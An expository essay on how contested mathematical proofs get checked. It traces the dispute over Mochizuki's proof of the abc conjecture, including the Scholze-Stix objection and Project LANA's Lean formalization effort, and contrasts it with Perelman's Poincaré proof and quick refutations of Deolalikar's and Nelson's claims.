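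Other readers had already found trouble in the proof of Corollary 3.12. Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) reports that Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago wrote in a blog post that mathematicians were reluctant to allege a problem because they could not point to a definitive error. In December 2017 Scholze responded publicly to the post, writing that the proof of the corollary had a gap. Brian Conrad, a number theorist who had reported on a 2015 workshop about the theory, also responded, saying that three people had since emailed him independently about the same part of the proof.

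Scholze and Stix trace the gap to the end of sub-step (xi) in the corollary's proof. There Mochizuki tells the reader to interpret the preceding discussion in the notation of the corollary, and concludes that the inequality holds without giving the calculation a reader would expect.

Mochizuki agrees that the inequality emerges at this point, but he thinks the hard part is Theorem 3.11. His 2026 report says that the step from the theorem to the corollary is "not so difficult". Yet the same report describes the comparison in that step as the essential nontrivial content of the theory, because it relates the height to N times itself. He has since divided the step into smaller parts so that readers can examine the comparison separately.

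### The missing squares

After a week of discussions with Mochizuki in March 2018, Scholze and Stix wrote a ten-page note that leaves out most of his terminology. They first use one of his own theorems to show that the curves in question contain exactly the same information as their symmetry groups, so choosing a Hodge theatre amounts to choosing a copy of the original curve. They then treat all the copies as the same curve and match identical objects in the obvious way. They observe that this makes Theorem 3.11 trivial, though not false.

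The remaining task is to keep track of units. The inequality compares two real numbers, but the theory places them on separate copies of the real number line. Comparing them requires first fixing how units on one line convert to units on the other. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all these lines and asked what each conversion should be.

The difficulty is that the Θ-link keeps a pattern of multiplication but discards which number generated it. The powers of r are r, r², r³ and so on, and the powers of r⁴ are r⁴, r⁸, r¹² and so on. As patterns of multiplication these sequences are identical, because each consists of one generator and all its powers. The link can match r with r⁴ only because it discards the difference between them. To get an inequality about Q, Mochizuki must at some point return from the patterns to the actual numbers, whose sizes differ by a factor of 4.

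One option is to use the same unit on every line. The conversions are then consistent, but the generators that came from r⁴, r⁹ and the other powers are all assigned the size of r, so the squares disappear from the inequality. For ℓ = 11 this leaves −Q/22 ≤ 3D − Q/22, or 0 ≤ 3D, which is true but gives no bound on Q.

The other option is to restore the squares by changing the unit on the left by a factor of j². Following the conversions all the way round the diagram then multiplies a number by j², as if a chain of currency exchanges had turned one euro into four. The lines no longer share a consistent scale, so no inequality follows. Averaging over j might repair the left half of the diagram, but not the whole diagram.

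On the last day of the discussions, Mochizuki answered that the diagram does agree once the blur is allowed for. Scholze and Stix replied that the blur would have to cover a factor of order ℓ², the same order as the average square, which is 11 in the example. A blur wide enough to hide that factor would also hide the difference between 11 · Q/22 and Q/22, and the bound on Q comes entirely from that difference. Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof and that small changes would not rescue the strategy.

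### Mochizuki's reply

Mochizuki agrees that the simplified theory leads at once to a contradiction, but says that it is not his theory. In his written reply of 2018, which Aberdein quotes, he calls the assumption that any two of the copies of the real numbers differ only by a positive factor "completely false". If he is right, looking for the correct conversion factor is a mistake, because the relation between the copies is more complicated than a change of unit.

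Mochizuki (2021), in *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory*, develops this answer at length. He calls his critics' position the "redundant copies school" and uses elementary examples to argue that objects can be identical in kind without being interchangeable. The two ends of a line segment are both single points, so as spaces they are exactly alike. But treating them as the same point turns the segment into a loop. Unlike a segment, a loop contains paths that return to their start but cannot be shrunk to a point.

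He also gives a numerical model, in which s stands for the material that the two theatres share, and A and B are positive numbers that may differ. The Θ-link defines s in two ways at once, as −2B from the left and as −A from the right. The theory then supposedly lets one rewrite the left-hand description in terms of A, so that s = −2A + e, where the error e is between 0 and 1. Since s is also −A, A = e, so A is at most 1.

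Someone who assumes from the start that A and B are the same number gets s = −2A and s = −A, which is impossible for a positive A. In Mochizuki's terms, the argument needs both descriptions of s to hold, joined by "and". Without the labels that keep A and B apart, only one description can hold, so the "and" becomes an "or". He thinks his critics removed the labels and then blamed him for the contradiction.

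The model shows that a contradiction in a simplified argument may come from the simplification, but it does not show that the original argument works. The link gives −2B = −A, so −2B can be rewritten as −2A + e only if e equals A. Saying that e is at most 1 is therefore the same as saying that A is at most 1, which was to be proved. In IUT, the proof depends on showing that the blur is small, and this is what Scholze and Stix deny.

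Mochizuki has another answer to the argument that a curve and its symmetry group contain the same information. He points out that a function and its derivative contain nearly the same information, since integrating the derivative recovers the function up to a constant. Yet the derivative can have useful properties that the function lacks. Shifting x by a constant changes the function f(x) = x but not its derivative, which is 1 everywhere. He says the groups similarly have symmetries that the full number systems lack, and that his method depends on these symmetries.

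This explains why working with groups might help someone find or organize a proof. But if two descriptions are fully equivalent, a correct proof using one should translate into a proof using the other, though perhaps a clumsier one. Scholze and Stix looked for a step that would not translate, and report that they found no point where working with the groups was essential.

### What labels can and cannot do

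Scholze answered publicly in April 2020, in the discussion below Peter Woit's blog post *Latest on abc*, where the participants included Taylor Dupuy, who had studied the theory in detail. Scholze argued that the multiplicative pattern generated by a theta value such as r⁴, considered abstractly, contains no information about r⁴, because it is just a copy of the counting numbers under addition. Mochizuki often refers to the "history" of an object, meaning how it was constructed. One can attach that history to the pattern as a label, but matching the pattern with another copy of the counting numbers does not transfer the label.

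The line segment example does not refute this. The segment's ends differ in position, one at 0 and the other at 1, and we can state that relation mathematically. Joining the ends changes it. The analogy holds only if the two theatres also have a stated relation that is lost when we treat them as the same curve. Mochizuki proposes the Θ-link as that relation, because no map that respects both addition and multiplication turns the powers of r into r.

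Scholze and Stix do not need such a map. In their version, the link connects only the abstract patterns, which match when both come from the same curve, so the link itself is not contradictory. The contradiction appears later, when someone assigns the shared pattern both the size of r and the sizes of its powers. On their reading, Mochizuki's labels delay this conflict but do not resolve it. In his published review of the papers, which Aberdein also quotes, Scholze wrote that it becomes "completely unclear" whether some object refers to the q-values or the Θ-values.

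James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length in 2025, drew a comparison with faulty code in the comments on Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*. Someone might run the left side of a faulty line on one computer and the right side on another, so that neither reports an error. Boyd wrote that Scholze and Stix run the whole line on one machine. David Roberts, a mathematician in the same discussion, compared Mochizuki's labels to worrying that two people must each put their name on their own copy of the complex numbers. Both comparisons describe the suspicion well, but they assume that the labels make no mathematical difference, which is the point in dispute.

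Dupuy proposed avoiding the contradiction by cutting Scholze and Stix's diagram at a particular place, so that nobody would have to convert units all the way round it. Scholze objected that the cut would separate the abstract patterns from the theta values. Those values are the source of the squares, so the cut would effectively remove the squares from the proof, and without them there is no bound on Q. A successful defence of Corollary 3.12 has to keep the squares in the calculation and still avoid the contradiction.

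### What a simplification must preserve

A critic may simplify an argument and show that the simpler version fails. This refutes the original only if every valid step in the original stays valid in the simpler version, because then a correct original would have given a correct simplification. Otherwise, the critic may have removed the idea that made the argument work.

Scholze and Stix justify one part of their simplification better than another. They can replace a Hodge theatre with a curve because Mochizuki's own theorems show how to translate between the two without loss. They have less support for choosing the obvious match between two copies, where Mochizuki uses all possible matches at once, which he calls a full poly-isomorphism. They report that the obvious match caused no problem that using all the matches would solve, and that Mochizuki could not convince them the full collection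 was needed. He describes their justification as "I don't see why not". That is unkind, but this part of their objection does rest on an unanswered challenge rather than a theorem.

Dupuy took an intermediate position in the 2020 discussion. He restated the note as a theorem with two assumptions: that one may identify the Hodge theatres, and that one may at the same time give r and its powers their ordinary sizes. He showed that together these assumptions amount to the equation ℓ(ℓ + 1)/12 = 1, which becomes 11 = 1 when ℓ = 11. Mochizuki rejects both assumptions, so Dupuy concluded that nobody had proved that the method must fail. But he also said that Mochizuki's papers did not contain a proof in the traditional sense, and he treated Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture.

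Dupuy's two conclusions are compatible. Showing that a method can never work requires ruling out every way of carrying it out, whereas showing that a proof has a gap only requires showing that the text does not justify a step. Scholze also makes the stronger claim, writing in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". The note supports this only as far as its simplifications are legitimate. It supports the weaker claim much better, because whoever offers a proof must justify a step once someone has questioned it, and sub-step (xi) does not explain how the squares survive. The version published in 2021 left that proof broadly unchanged. Kirti Joshi thinks Scholze and Stix are also mistaken, but he agrees that the proof is incomplete. His *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) says that his own work repairs it.

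This also helps explain why each side says the other has missed the point. Mochizuki starts from the distinction between the copies, so he regards any argument that removes it as being about something else. Scholze thinks Mochizuki still has to justify that distinction, given the theorem that the copies contain the same information. Neither can persuade the other by repeating the calculation, because they already agree on what follows from identifying the copies.

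It would be more useful if Mochizuki or a supporter pointed to a single step where the obvious match between two copies gives a wrong result and the full collection of matches gives a right one. In the 2020 discussion, Scholze said he knew of no diagram that becomes consistent only when one gives up the obvious match. A participant posting as UF tried to give an example from another part of the theory, in which Mochizuki links theatres by a logarithm. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so it does not preserve the arithmetic on the two sides, and UF suggested that the obvious match would impose two incompatible kinds of arithmetic on the same material. Scholze replied that allowing more matches only replaces each side with an identical copy of itself, and the logarithm between them still does not preserve the arithmetic.

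## Getting a theory explained to outsiders

Mathematicians usually settle an argument about a proof when others learn it well enough to write it out themselves. With Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, this took less than four years. Mochizuki released his papers in 2012, and by July 2026 no independent reconstruction of his proof had won general acceptance, although several groups of capable people had tried to learn the theory.

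### Perelman's proof and the three teams that rewrote it

In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked about finite three-dimensional spaces that have no edge and in which every loop can shrink to a point. The conjecture is that any such space is a sphere, apart from stretching and bending. In 1982 Richard Hamilton introduced an equation, the Ricci flow, that he hoped would show this by gradually changing the distances in the space:

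∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g).

Here g gives the distances and Ric(g) measures curvature. Regions that curve like a sphere shrink, and irregularities tend to even out, roughly as heat spreads through metal. A round three-dimensional sphere of radius r₀ stays round, and its radius r at time t satisfies r² = r₀² − 4t, so it disappears at t = r₀²/4. A less regular space may form a thin neck that pinches off before the rest becomes round. Hamilton planned to cut the neck, cap both ends and restart the flow. This would not work for one kind of singularity, known as the cigar, which he could not rule out.

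Perelman ruled out the cigar in the first of his three preprints, posted in November 2002. He found a quantity that never decreases under the flow and used it to show that the space cannot become too thin. If the curvature in a small enough ball of radius r is at most 1/r², the ball's volume is at least κr³, where κ is a positive number that depends only on the starting space and the time elapsed. In the cigar, the volume of a large, nearly flat ball grows only like r², so it is eventually less than the required κr³.

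The second preprint, from March 2003, showed how to cut and cap the space so that any finite period needs only finitely many cuts. The third, from July, showed that a space of Poincaré's kind disappears completely in a finite time. The pieces that disappear all have known shapes, so undoing the cuts shows that the original space was a sphere.

The three preprints total fewer than 70 pages and leave out a great deal. Perelman never submitted them to a journal or wrote a longer version. But in April 2003 he lectured and held question sessions at MIT and Stony Brook, and specialists found that he could answer technical questions directly. When the geometer Vitali Kapovitch emailed to ask whether the first preprint carried out enough of Hamilton's programme to prove a wider conjecture by William Thurston, Perelman replied, "That's correct." He soon returned to St Petersburg and left others to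 write out the proof.

Three teams had done so by the summer of 2006. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott had been posting notes on a public website since 2003, and they released a complete version of about 200 pages in May. Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published 328 pages in June. In July, John Morgan and Gang Tian posted a manuscript of nearly 500 pages that became a book. Kleiner and Lott reported that some of Perelman's statements were wrong and some of his arguments incomplete, but that his own methods could repair all of them.

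The three reconstructions were not fully independent. Cao and Zhu had to publish an erratum because part of their paper followed Kleiner and Lott's notes without credit, and all three teams had access to the same lectures and workshops. Even so, each team had to work out the many details that Perelman had left to the reader, so a fatal gap would have gone unnoticed only if all three had missed it.

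This was possible partly because geometers had worked on the Ricci flow for twenty years before Perelman's first preprint, so dozens of people already knew the equation, its standard estimates and where Hamilton had got stuck. Perelman also wrote in terms they knew. When he defined something new, they could compute it for a round sphere or a cylinder and see what it did.

The proof also came in parts that people could check separately. Geometers could confirm and use the volume bound before anyone had checked the surgery. Tobias Colding and William Minicozzi found a second proof that the space disappears in finite time. Thurston's wider conjecture needed a further theorem, whose proof Perelman promised but never posted. Other mathematicians proved it later, and the proof of Poincaré's conjecture did not depend on it.

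### The first attempts to learn IUT, 2012 to 2016

When Mochizuki released his papers in August 2012, number theorists could not start by comparing his methods with familiar ones, the way Hamilton's followers had with Perelman's. By November some of them had lost patience. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil (2012) wrote that an argument becomes a proof only once it can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job. She added that it would be nice of other mathematicians to try to understand the argument, but that they have no responsibility to do so.

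Mochizuki did explain the theory, mostly in Kyoto. Go Yamashita, Yuichiro Hoshi and Mohamed Saïdi studied it with him, then ran seminars and wrote surveys. They and other sympathetic readers warned newcomers not to rely on their existing intuition about the subject. That may have been good advice, but it made the theory harder to judge, because experts use their intuition to find where a proof is likely to fail. The international group Project LANA (2026) writes in its interim report on IUT that many outside experts in these years could not tell which points they would have to check to be sure of the whole proof.

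In December 2015 the Clay Mathematics Institute held a workshop on the theory in Oxford. Number theorists who were new to it read Mochizuki's earlier papers and presented them to one another. According to Brian Conrad's published account, this went fairly well until the lectures reached the IUT papers. The speakers then gave one definition after another with few examples, and much of the audience could no longer follow. Mochizuki did not attend but answered questions by video link. Kiran Kedlaya of the University of California, San Diego, who had presented some of the earlier work, recalled in his statement for ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that the workshop had not led to a breakthrough but was "very enlightening".

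A second workshop followed in Kyoto in July 2016, and this time Mochizuki lectured in person. Participants learned more about the individual constructions. Vesselin Dimitrov, then at Yale, told *Nature* that he could follow many of the arguments to some extent but still did not understand the overall strategy. Kedlaya told the magazine that he had once hoped for a verdict by 2017 and now expected to wait at least three more years.

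Both workshops taught the theory in the order Mochizuki had built it, so newcomers had to absorb hundreds of pages of definitions before they reached the inequality and could see what the definitions were for. Perelman's readers, by contrast, knew from the first day what each estimate was meant to achieve.

### A week in Kyoto and what followed

Scholze and Stix did better by starting from the inequality and asking where it came from. They discussed it with Mochizuki and Hoshi in Kyoto from 15 to 20 March 2018 and left convinced that the proof of Corollary 3.12 had a gap. The meeting shifted the dispute from whether anyone could read the papers to the much more precise question of whether one could treat several copies of an object as the same.

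It also ended most efforts to learn the theory. Kedlaya says these stalled partly because progress was slow and partly because number theorists widely believed that Scholze and Stix had found a basic inconsistency. He kept in touch with some of the experts and concluded that the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication, so he still considered the question open.

Mochizuki says there is an impasse because his critics have not studied his papers and are attacking a theory of their own. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), he says that quite a number of mathematicians understand the theory and have verified it many times. He complains that Scholze and Stix never stated, let alone proved, how their simplified version relates to the original, and that they have refused his repeated offers to continue the discussion by email,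 by video or in person. He reports that when he asks other mathematicians for such a proof, they either don't answer or tell him that Scholze and Stix are top mathematicians.

He compares the situation to a crowd that believes Pythagoras' theorem is x² · y² = z² instead of x² + y² = z². Someone in the crowd could easily refute the multiplication version, and even have a computer confirm the refutation, without showing anything about the real theorem.

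The complaint is partly fair, because Scholze and Stix did leave part of their simplification unproved, and deferring to their reputation is a poor substitute for reading the papers. But the comparison with Pythagoras works only if the critics' supposed mistake is as easy to point out as confusing a plus sign with a multiplication sign. Mochizuki has not managed to show most of the people who have asked him what distinction the critics are supposed to have missed.

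In his progress report of April 2026, Mochizuki gives his own account of why explaining the theory to outsiders has not worked. He says that the supposedly difficult part is in fact simple, but when he tells people this, they take it as an insult to their intelligence or find it inconceivable that the abc inequality could follow from something so simple. If he then advises them to study the papers in detail, they reply that they can't find the motivation without first seeing a clear summary that gives them confidence in the theory. The summary he offers is simple, so they raise their original objections again.

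### Joshi's translation and Boyd's interviews

Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona tried to break the deadlock by restating the theory in more widely known terms. In a series of preprints that began in 2021, he used perfectoid fields, a kind of number system that Scholze himself had introduced. Each of these fields has a simpler companion, called its tilt, and different fields can have the same tilt. Mochizuki's critics think the copies in his theory differ only in their labels. Joshi proposed to use perfectoid fields to tell the copies apart, so that the difference between two copies would be a provable fact about the fields.

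Joshi's translation of Mochizuki's theory was a reasonable way to answer the objection, and it used mathematics that the critics knew better than anyone. In 2024 Joshi claimed that it led to a proof of the abc conjecture. Scholze, the reader best placed to check that mathematics, looked at the work and did not accept the claim. Mochizuki rejected the work even more firmly. In a 2025 report, he repeated his view that Joshi is not an expert in either of the two fields the preprints draw on, and compared their contents to the hallucinations of a chatbot.

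James Douglas Boyd, who runs the website SciSci Research, tried asking Mochizuki questions. They were in contact from autumn 2023, and they corrected drafts of a long survey based on their conversations until summer 2025. Mochizuki says these exchanges smoothly resolved many mathematical inaccuracies.

In September 2025 Boyd published a second article, on the controversy. In the passages that Mochizuki quotes, Boyd sided with the critics about the labels on the copies and wrote that mathematicians are unlikely to keep the labels when they are free to remove them. He doubted that the dispute would end in Mochizuki's favour. Mochizuki replied with a long report accusing Boyd of betrayal. He said Boyd had told him several times that even an amateur could see that the main claims of Scholze and Stix were absurd.

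Boyd is not a research mathematician, so his opinion of the proof counts for little. His case is more useful as evidence about explaining the theory to outsiders. The author gave him an unusual amount of time, and the two began on friendly terms, but Boyd still came to think that the critics had described the set-up correctly.

### Project LANA

Fumiharu Kato, a mathematician now at ZEN University in Japan, began planning a more systematic attempt in the autumn of 2023. He had heard Johan Commelin of Utrecht University lecture in Tokyo about a project, led by Commelin and Adam Topaz of the University of Alberta, to check a difficult theorem of Scholze's in Lean. Kato wondered whether the same method could resolve the dispute over IUT. Commelin had been asked this before and had always answered that it would need people from Japan who knew the theory.

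Kedlaya joined in April 2024. The project also needed an insider but wanted to stay somewhat independent of Mochizuki. In December 2024 Kato persuaded Hoshi, Mochizuki's colleague in Kyoto and a participant in the 2018 discussions, to become an active member. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT* (2026) lists these five as the core members, with about seven students and postdoctoral researchers. LANA stands for "Lean for ANAbelian geometry". Much of the project's money comes from the businessman Nobuo Kawakami, who has also offered a million dollars for a published paper showing an essential flaw in IUT.

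The members spent 2024 preparing and then met for intensive bootcamps. At the first, in Kamakura and Zushi in February 2025, they tried to follow the argument from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 and ran into a difficulty they came to call the "wall". Three more bootcamps that year, in Kelowna, Tokyo and Zaandam, did not get them past it. Before the fifth, in San Diego in February 2026, Topaz and Kato sent Hoshi written questions about the exact points they could not follow. By the end of that week they could state the difficulty as the question of whether a particular diagram is consistent.

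They announced the project on 31 March 2026. Topaz said the team had come back to the same point from several directions, understanding it better each time, but could not get past it. Hoshi wrote in ZEN University's collection that his job had been to explain the theory, and that he had not yet fully done so because many members still saw an insurmountable wall.

Project LANA's interim report followed on 17 July. Its members tried to write a reasonably precise survey of the disputed argument at a readable length, which they believe nobody had done before. They replaced some of Mochizuki's objects with simpler ones, noted where they had done so, and began with an example that any student of algebra can follow.

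The ordinary integers share three properties with the polynomials whose coefficients are remainders on division by 3. In both systems, every nonzero element factors into primes in essentially one way, there are infinitely many primes, and only 1 and −1 divide everything. Pairing off the primes of the two systems therefore gives a correspondence that preserves multiplication. It does not preserve addition, since 1 + 1 is a prime in the integers but equals −1 in the polynomials.

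Some constructions that seem to need addition still carry over. For example, the integers of the form 4m + 6n are exactly the multiples of 2, because 2 is the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6. One can find a greatest common divisor by comparing factorizations, so someone who knows only how to multiply can carry out the construction on either side, and the results will correspond. The question in IUT is how much more one can share through a link of this kind. According to the report, the example lacks several concepts the real argument needs.

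### The equation LANA could not prove

Mochizuki bounds the size of an object he calls the q-pilot, which is essentially the number r from the outline of his theory. The third IUT paper says there are "two tautologically equivalent ways" to calculate this size. The direct way uses the ordinary arithmetic of the right-hand theatre and gives −Q/22 when ℓ = 11.

The other way is to keep only the part of that arithmetic that the Θ-link shares and interpret it as the powers of r in the left-hand theatre. The next steps are to apply the construction of Theorem 3.11 and express the result in the right-hand theatre as a family of possible regions. If −Q/22 has to be one of the possible sizes, it can't exceed the upper limit for the family, and this is Corollary 3.12.

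LANA's members cannot see why it has to be one of them. They write the missing statement as an equation between two maps,

η_q = η_anab(S).

Each map converts a scale attached to the shared material into a scale of volumes. The first uses the direct calculation. The second uses the reconstruction from shared material and depends on the choice of a region S. The members need to prove that the two maps are equal for some suitable S. They believe that Corollary 3.12, and with it the abc conjecture, would follow. They have no proof of this equation, and they say that it is "not manifestly false".

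*Project LANA Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), ZEN University's press release for the report, says that the IUT papers do not clearly explain why the two calculations are equivalent, or how one of the several possible outputs is identified with the input data.

Part of the trouble is vocabulary. Mochizuki says that the output is "linked" to the input by the full collection of matches between them. According to the report, any two of the objects in question can be matched in some way, so knowing that a match exists is uninformative. "Linked" must therefore mean something more specific, and the authors need a definition before they can write the argument in Lean. Seminar audiences had been asking this sort of question since 2015, but it is now precise enough that an answer would be easy to recognize.

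The report agrees with much of what Scholze and Stix say. It redraws their diagram in its own terms and confirms that the conversions around the diagram are inconsistent and that fixing them would make the inequality useless.

But according to the report, this does not refute the proof. Scholze and Stix need a common scale because they compare a size on the left of the Θ-link with one on the right. As LANA understands the argument, Mochizuki first brings the output to the right-hand side and compares two sizes there, so he does not need the diagram to be consistent. The report also says that Scholze and Stix treated the blur as acting directly on the final numbers, whereas it affects the choice of S at an earlier stage.

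This weakens the claim that the method cannot work, but it does not support the claim that Mochizuki has proved Corollary 3.12. The comparison on the right-hand side is legitimate only if the equation between the two maps holds. The report takes no position on how hard the problem would be to fix. Many of the project's members, though not all, think the original paper contains no proof that one could formalize. The project suspended judgement on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture.

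Mochizuki had given a more hopeful account three months earlier. After the San Diego meeting, Topaz wrote the outline of the argument in Lean and sent it to Kyoto, where Mochizuki's group wrote more code to fill in the disputed part. In his April report, Mochizuki describes working with mathematicians who knew Lean well and IUT only superficially. He writes that the old misunderstandings reappeared in a friendly, laboratory-like setting, until the code cleared them up and recorded the logic of the final step in a form nobody could deny. He adds that the code is still skeletal and works as an explanation only for people who already know the basic set-up.

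LANA's members do know the set-up but were not persuaded. In their July report, they welcome the exchange but say that the code contains many black boxes (parts it assumes without proof) and that the wall is still there. Other mathematicians could not compare the two accounts because Mochizuki's code was not ready for release. LANA's introduction says in one place that the project published its own code on 17 July and in another that it decided not to.

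### What separates the two cases

Mochizuki has written far more exposition than Perelman. He counts five survey papers on IUT, and he has answered questions for weeks at a time. Perelman gave a few lectures, replied to some emails and stopped. The amount of help each author gave therefore cannot explain why Perelman's proof spread and Mochizuki's did not.

The kind of help each author gave explains more. When Perelman's audience asked about estimates, his answers were about estimates. Scholze and Stix asked Mochizuki where treating the copies as one object would give a wrong result, and he replied that their question came from a misunderstanding of the theory. He may be right, but being told that a question is wrong gives the questioner nothing to check. An answer in Scholze and Stix's own terms, even clumsy ones, would have settled the matter.

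IUT has also lacked an intermediate result that outsiders could check and use, the way geometers used Perelman's volume bound. Boyd suggested extracting the new anabelian geometry from the theory and presenting it in a short, simple paper without the claim about abc. Mochizuki called the separation mathematically meaningless because he thinks both rest on the same mathematics. Benjamin Collas, who works in Kyoto and finds many of the theory's concepts useful, is trying something similar on a larger scale. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that he is organizing an international research year for 2027 and 2028, during which specialists can work on the surrounding geometry without having to take a side on the disputed part.

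The contrast may exist partly because Perelman's proof was right. Nobody can explain why a step follows if it doesn't, so repeated failure to explain a step is some evidence that it is wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on who was listening. The confusion at Oxford is weak evidence, since the participants had a week and began with almost no knowledge of the theory. Mochizuki could say that most later critics hadn't done the reading.

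He cannot easily say it of LANA. Its members publicly committed to neutrality and worked on the argument for more than a year, taught by one of his closest colleagues. Hoshi doubts that many people outside the theory's circle have tried as seriously to understand it. Their failure to derive Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11 is better evidence of a gap than anything before it except the 2018 note, and it does not depend on the simplifications Mochizuki criticizes in that note. It isn't proof, because a dozen people can all miss the same thing.

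Some mathematicians elsewhere accept the theory. Mochizuki names Emmanuel Lepage, an anabelian geometer in France, who he says could see no mathematical reason to deny its validity. But the theory has not had a reader like Kleiner or Morgan, who learned a whole proof as outsiders, wrote it out in full and could then defend every step to other experts without asking its author. LANA has come closest to producing such readers. Kato, Commelin, Kedlaya and Topaz can now explain the argument to other number theorists as far as the equation between the two maps, but no further.

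## Testing a claim without following the whole argument

Learning a theory well enough to rewrite its main proof can take years, and Project LANA's members spent more than a year without getting past Corollary 3.12. A mathematician with less time can sometimes refute a claim without learning the theory, for instance by applying the argument to a problem whose answer they already know. Such tests have exposed wrong proofs within days, but a proof that passes them may still be wrong.

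### Running an argument where it should fail

One of Aaronson's warning signs was an argument that seems to prove too much. Richard Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, describes checking his own work for this by asking whether a slightly altered version of his proof would prove something he knows is false.

A commenter on Lipton's blog told a story about a young Berkeley professor who thought he had proved the Riemann hypothesis and telephoned his former adviser, Serge Lang. Lang asked which properties of the zeta function the proof used. He could reject the proof without hearing any of its steps, because another function has all of those properties but does not satisfy the hypothesis.

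Lipton was writing about a more public case. Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* recounts that in August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories emailed a few leading researchers a claimed proof that P does not equal NP. Whether the two are equal is another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most researchers expect that some problems in NP are not in P.

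Deolalikar worked with the problem k-SAT. The input is a list of clauses, each joining k variables or their negations with "or", such as "x or not-y or z". The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. If k is 3 or more, a fast method for k-SAT would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Proving that k-SAT has no fast method would prove that P does not equal NP.

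Deolalikar's argument drew on results from statistical physics about random formulas. When a formula has enough clauses, its solutions split into exponentially many clusters, and getting from one cluster to another means changing a fixed fraction of the variables. He claimed that describing such a set of solutions takes an enormous number of independent parameters, and that fast algorithms can only produce sets that need far fewer.

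Readers tested this on XORSAT, which replaces "or" with "exclusive or". If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause requires a sum to be odd or even. Suppose x + y + z is odd and y + z + w is even. Adding the two shows that x + w is odd, because y and z each appear twice and so don't affect whether the total is odd or even. A computer can quickly solve the whole problem by eliminating variables this way, as with ordinary simultaneous equations, so XORSAT is in P.

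But random XORSAT formulas also have exponentially many clusters of solutions that are far apart. Cristopher Moore pointed this out in the comments on Lipton and Regan's *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (2010), within days of the announcement, and added that mathematicians had proved it. XORSAT is easy to solve, so clusters alone can't make a problem hard. Deolalikar's argument could work only if some step used a property that k-SAT has and XORSAT lacks.

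Deolalikar replied that the solutions of XORSAT have a short description because the equations are linear. This is true, but his critics answered that people know this description only because they know how to solve the equations. Perhaps k-SAT also has a short description that nobody has found. Ruling that out is the hard part of the problem, and he seemed to be assuming there is none. A commenter on Lipton and Regan's *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (2010) compared the paper to the blueprint of a car that would apparently run just as well on tap water. When people object, the inventor replies that everyone knows cars can't run on water.

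Ryan Williams found a version of the test that does not involve linear equations. It starts with a k-SAT formula that has a solution, and swaps the meanings of true and false for every variable that is true in that solution. Setting every variable to false now satisfies the formula, so a trivial algorithm that tries only that assignment solves every formula altered this way. But the swap doesn't change the distances between solutions, so the clusters keep exactly the same shape. The shape of the set of solutions therefore can't be what makes k-SAT hard.

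The test showed that something was missing from the proof, but other readers had to examine the argument itself to find the wrong step. In Lipton's *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (2010), Neil Immerman, an expert on the logic that Deolalikar used, objected that the paper's description of fast algorithms covered only a class weaker than P. Terence Tao and others then noticed that the paper used "number of parameters" in two senses, depending on whether a description may include extra variables that are later discarded. The claim about fast algorithms needed one sense, while the claim about k-SAT probably needed the other.

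The test did not completely rule out the strategy either. Dimitris Achlioptas noted that the clusters in XORSAT are linearly related and that there is no reason to expect this in k-SAT. Someone might base a proof on that difference, but they would have to state it as a lemma. Russell Impagliazzo had asked for such a lemma in the comments on Lipton's *Update on Deolalikar’s Proof that P≠NP* (2010) and wanted to be able to see that it failed for random linear equations.

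Lipton's *Deolalikar's Claim* (2011) reports that a year later Deolalikar still believed he had a proof and said that referees were checking it. The test mainly helped everyone else, because it gave them a good reason to stop reading. Aaronson wrote in *The ethics of scientific betting* (2010) that someone who had proved the theorem should be able to explain immediately why the proof fails for XORSAT. An author can give that explanation in a paragraph, and a reader can judge it without knowing the rest of the paper.

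### Questioning the weakest step

Sometimes a reader can see which step is most likely to fail and ask the author about it. Tao did this with Edward Nelson's claim that the Peano axioms are inconsistent. In *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, Baez (2011) reported the claim on 27 September, said the main argument was too technical for him and asked readers to explain it. Less than two hours later he posted an objection from Tao, who had read only Nelson's short outline. Tao thought the outline was too sketchy to count as a proof but detailed enough to show where the error would be.

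Nelson relied on Gregory Chaitin's theorem about the complexity of a number, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For every consistent theory there is a bound ℓ such that the theory can't prove that any particular number has complexity above ℓ. Otherwise, a program could search the theory's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the number. If this program were shorter than ℓ, it would be shorter than the theory had proved possible for any program that prints that number. So ℓ must be larger than the length of this program, which includes a checker for the theory's proofs.

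Nelson could not assume that his whole theory was consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem such a theory cannot prove its own consistency. He therefore used only proofs whose complexity was below some limit ℓ. The argument required a great many different limits, but he used the same ℓ for all of them.

Tao objected that a checker must contain the limit it enforces, and some limits take too many bits to write. Suppose ℓ is 10 bits. There are only 2,047 strings of at most 10 bits, but Nelson's argument would use at least 2,048 different limits, so at least one limit needs more than 10 bits. The checker for that limit is too long for Chaitin's theorem to apply with this ℓ.

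Nelson answered that he used a single checker for the whole theory, with no limit built in. Tao replied that such a checker might find a proof above every limit Nelson had set. To get a contradiction from that proof, Nelson would have to assume the whole theory was consistent, which he had agreed he could not do. Nelson withdrew the claim on 1 October, writing that Tao was right. In *inconsistency of P*, a message to a mailing list for logicians, Nelson (2011) called the error irreparable and thanked Daniel Tausk, who had found it independently.

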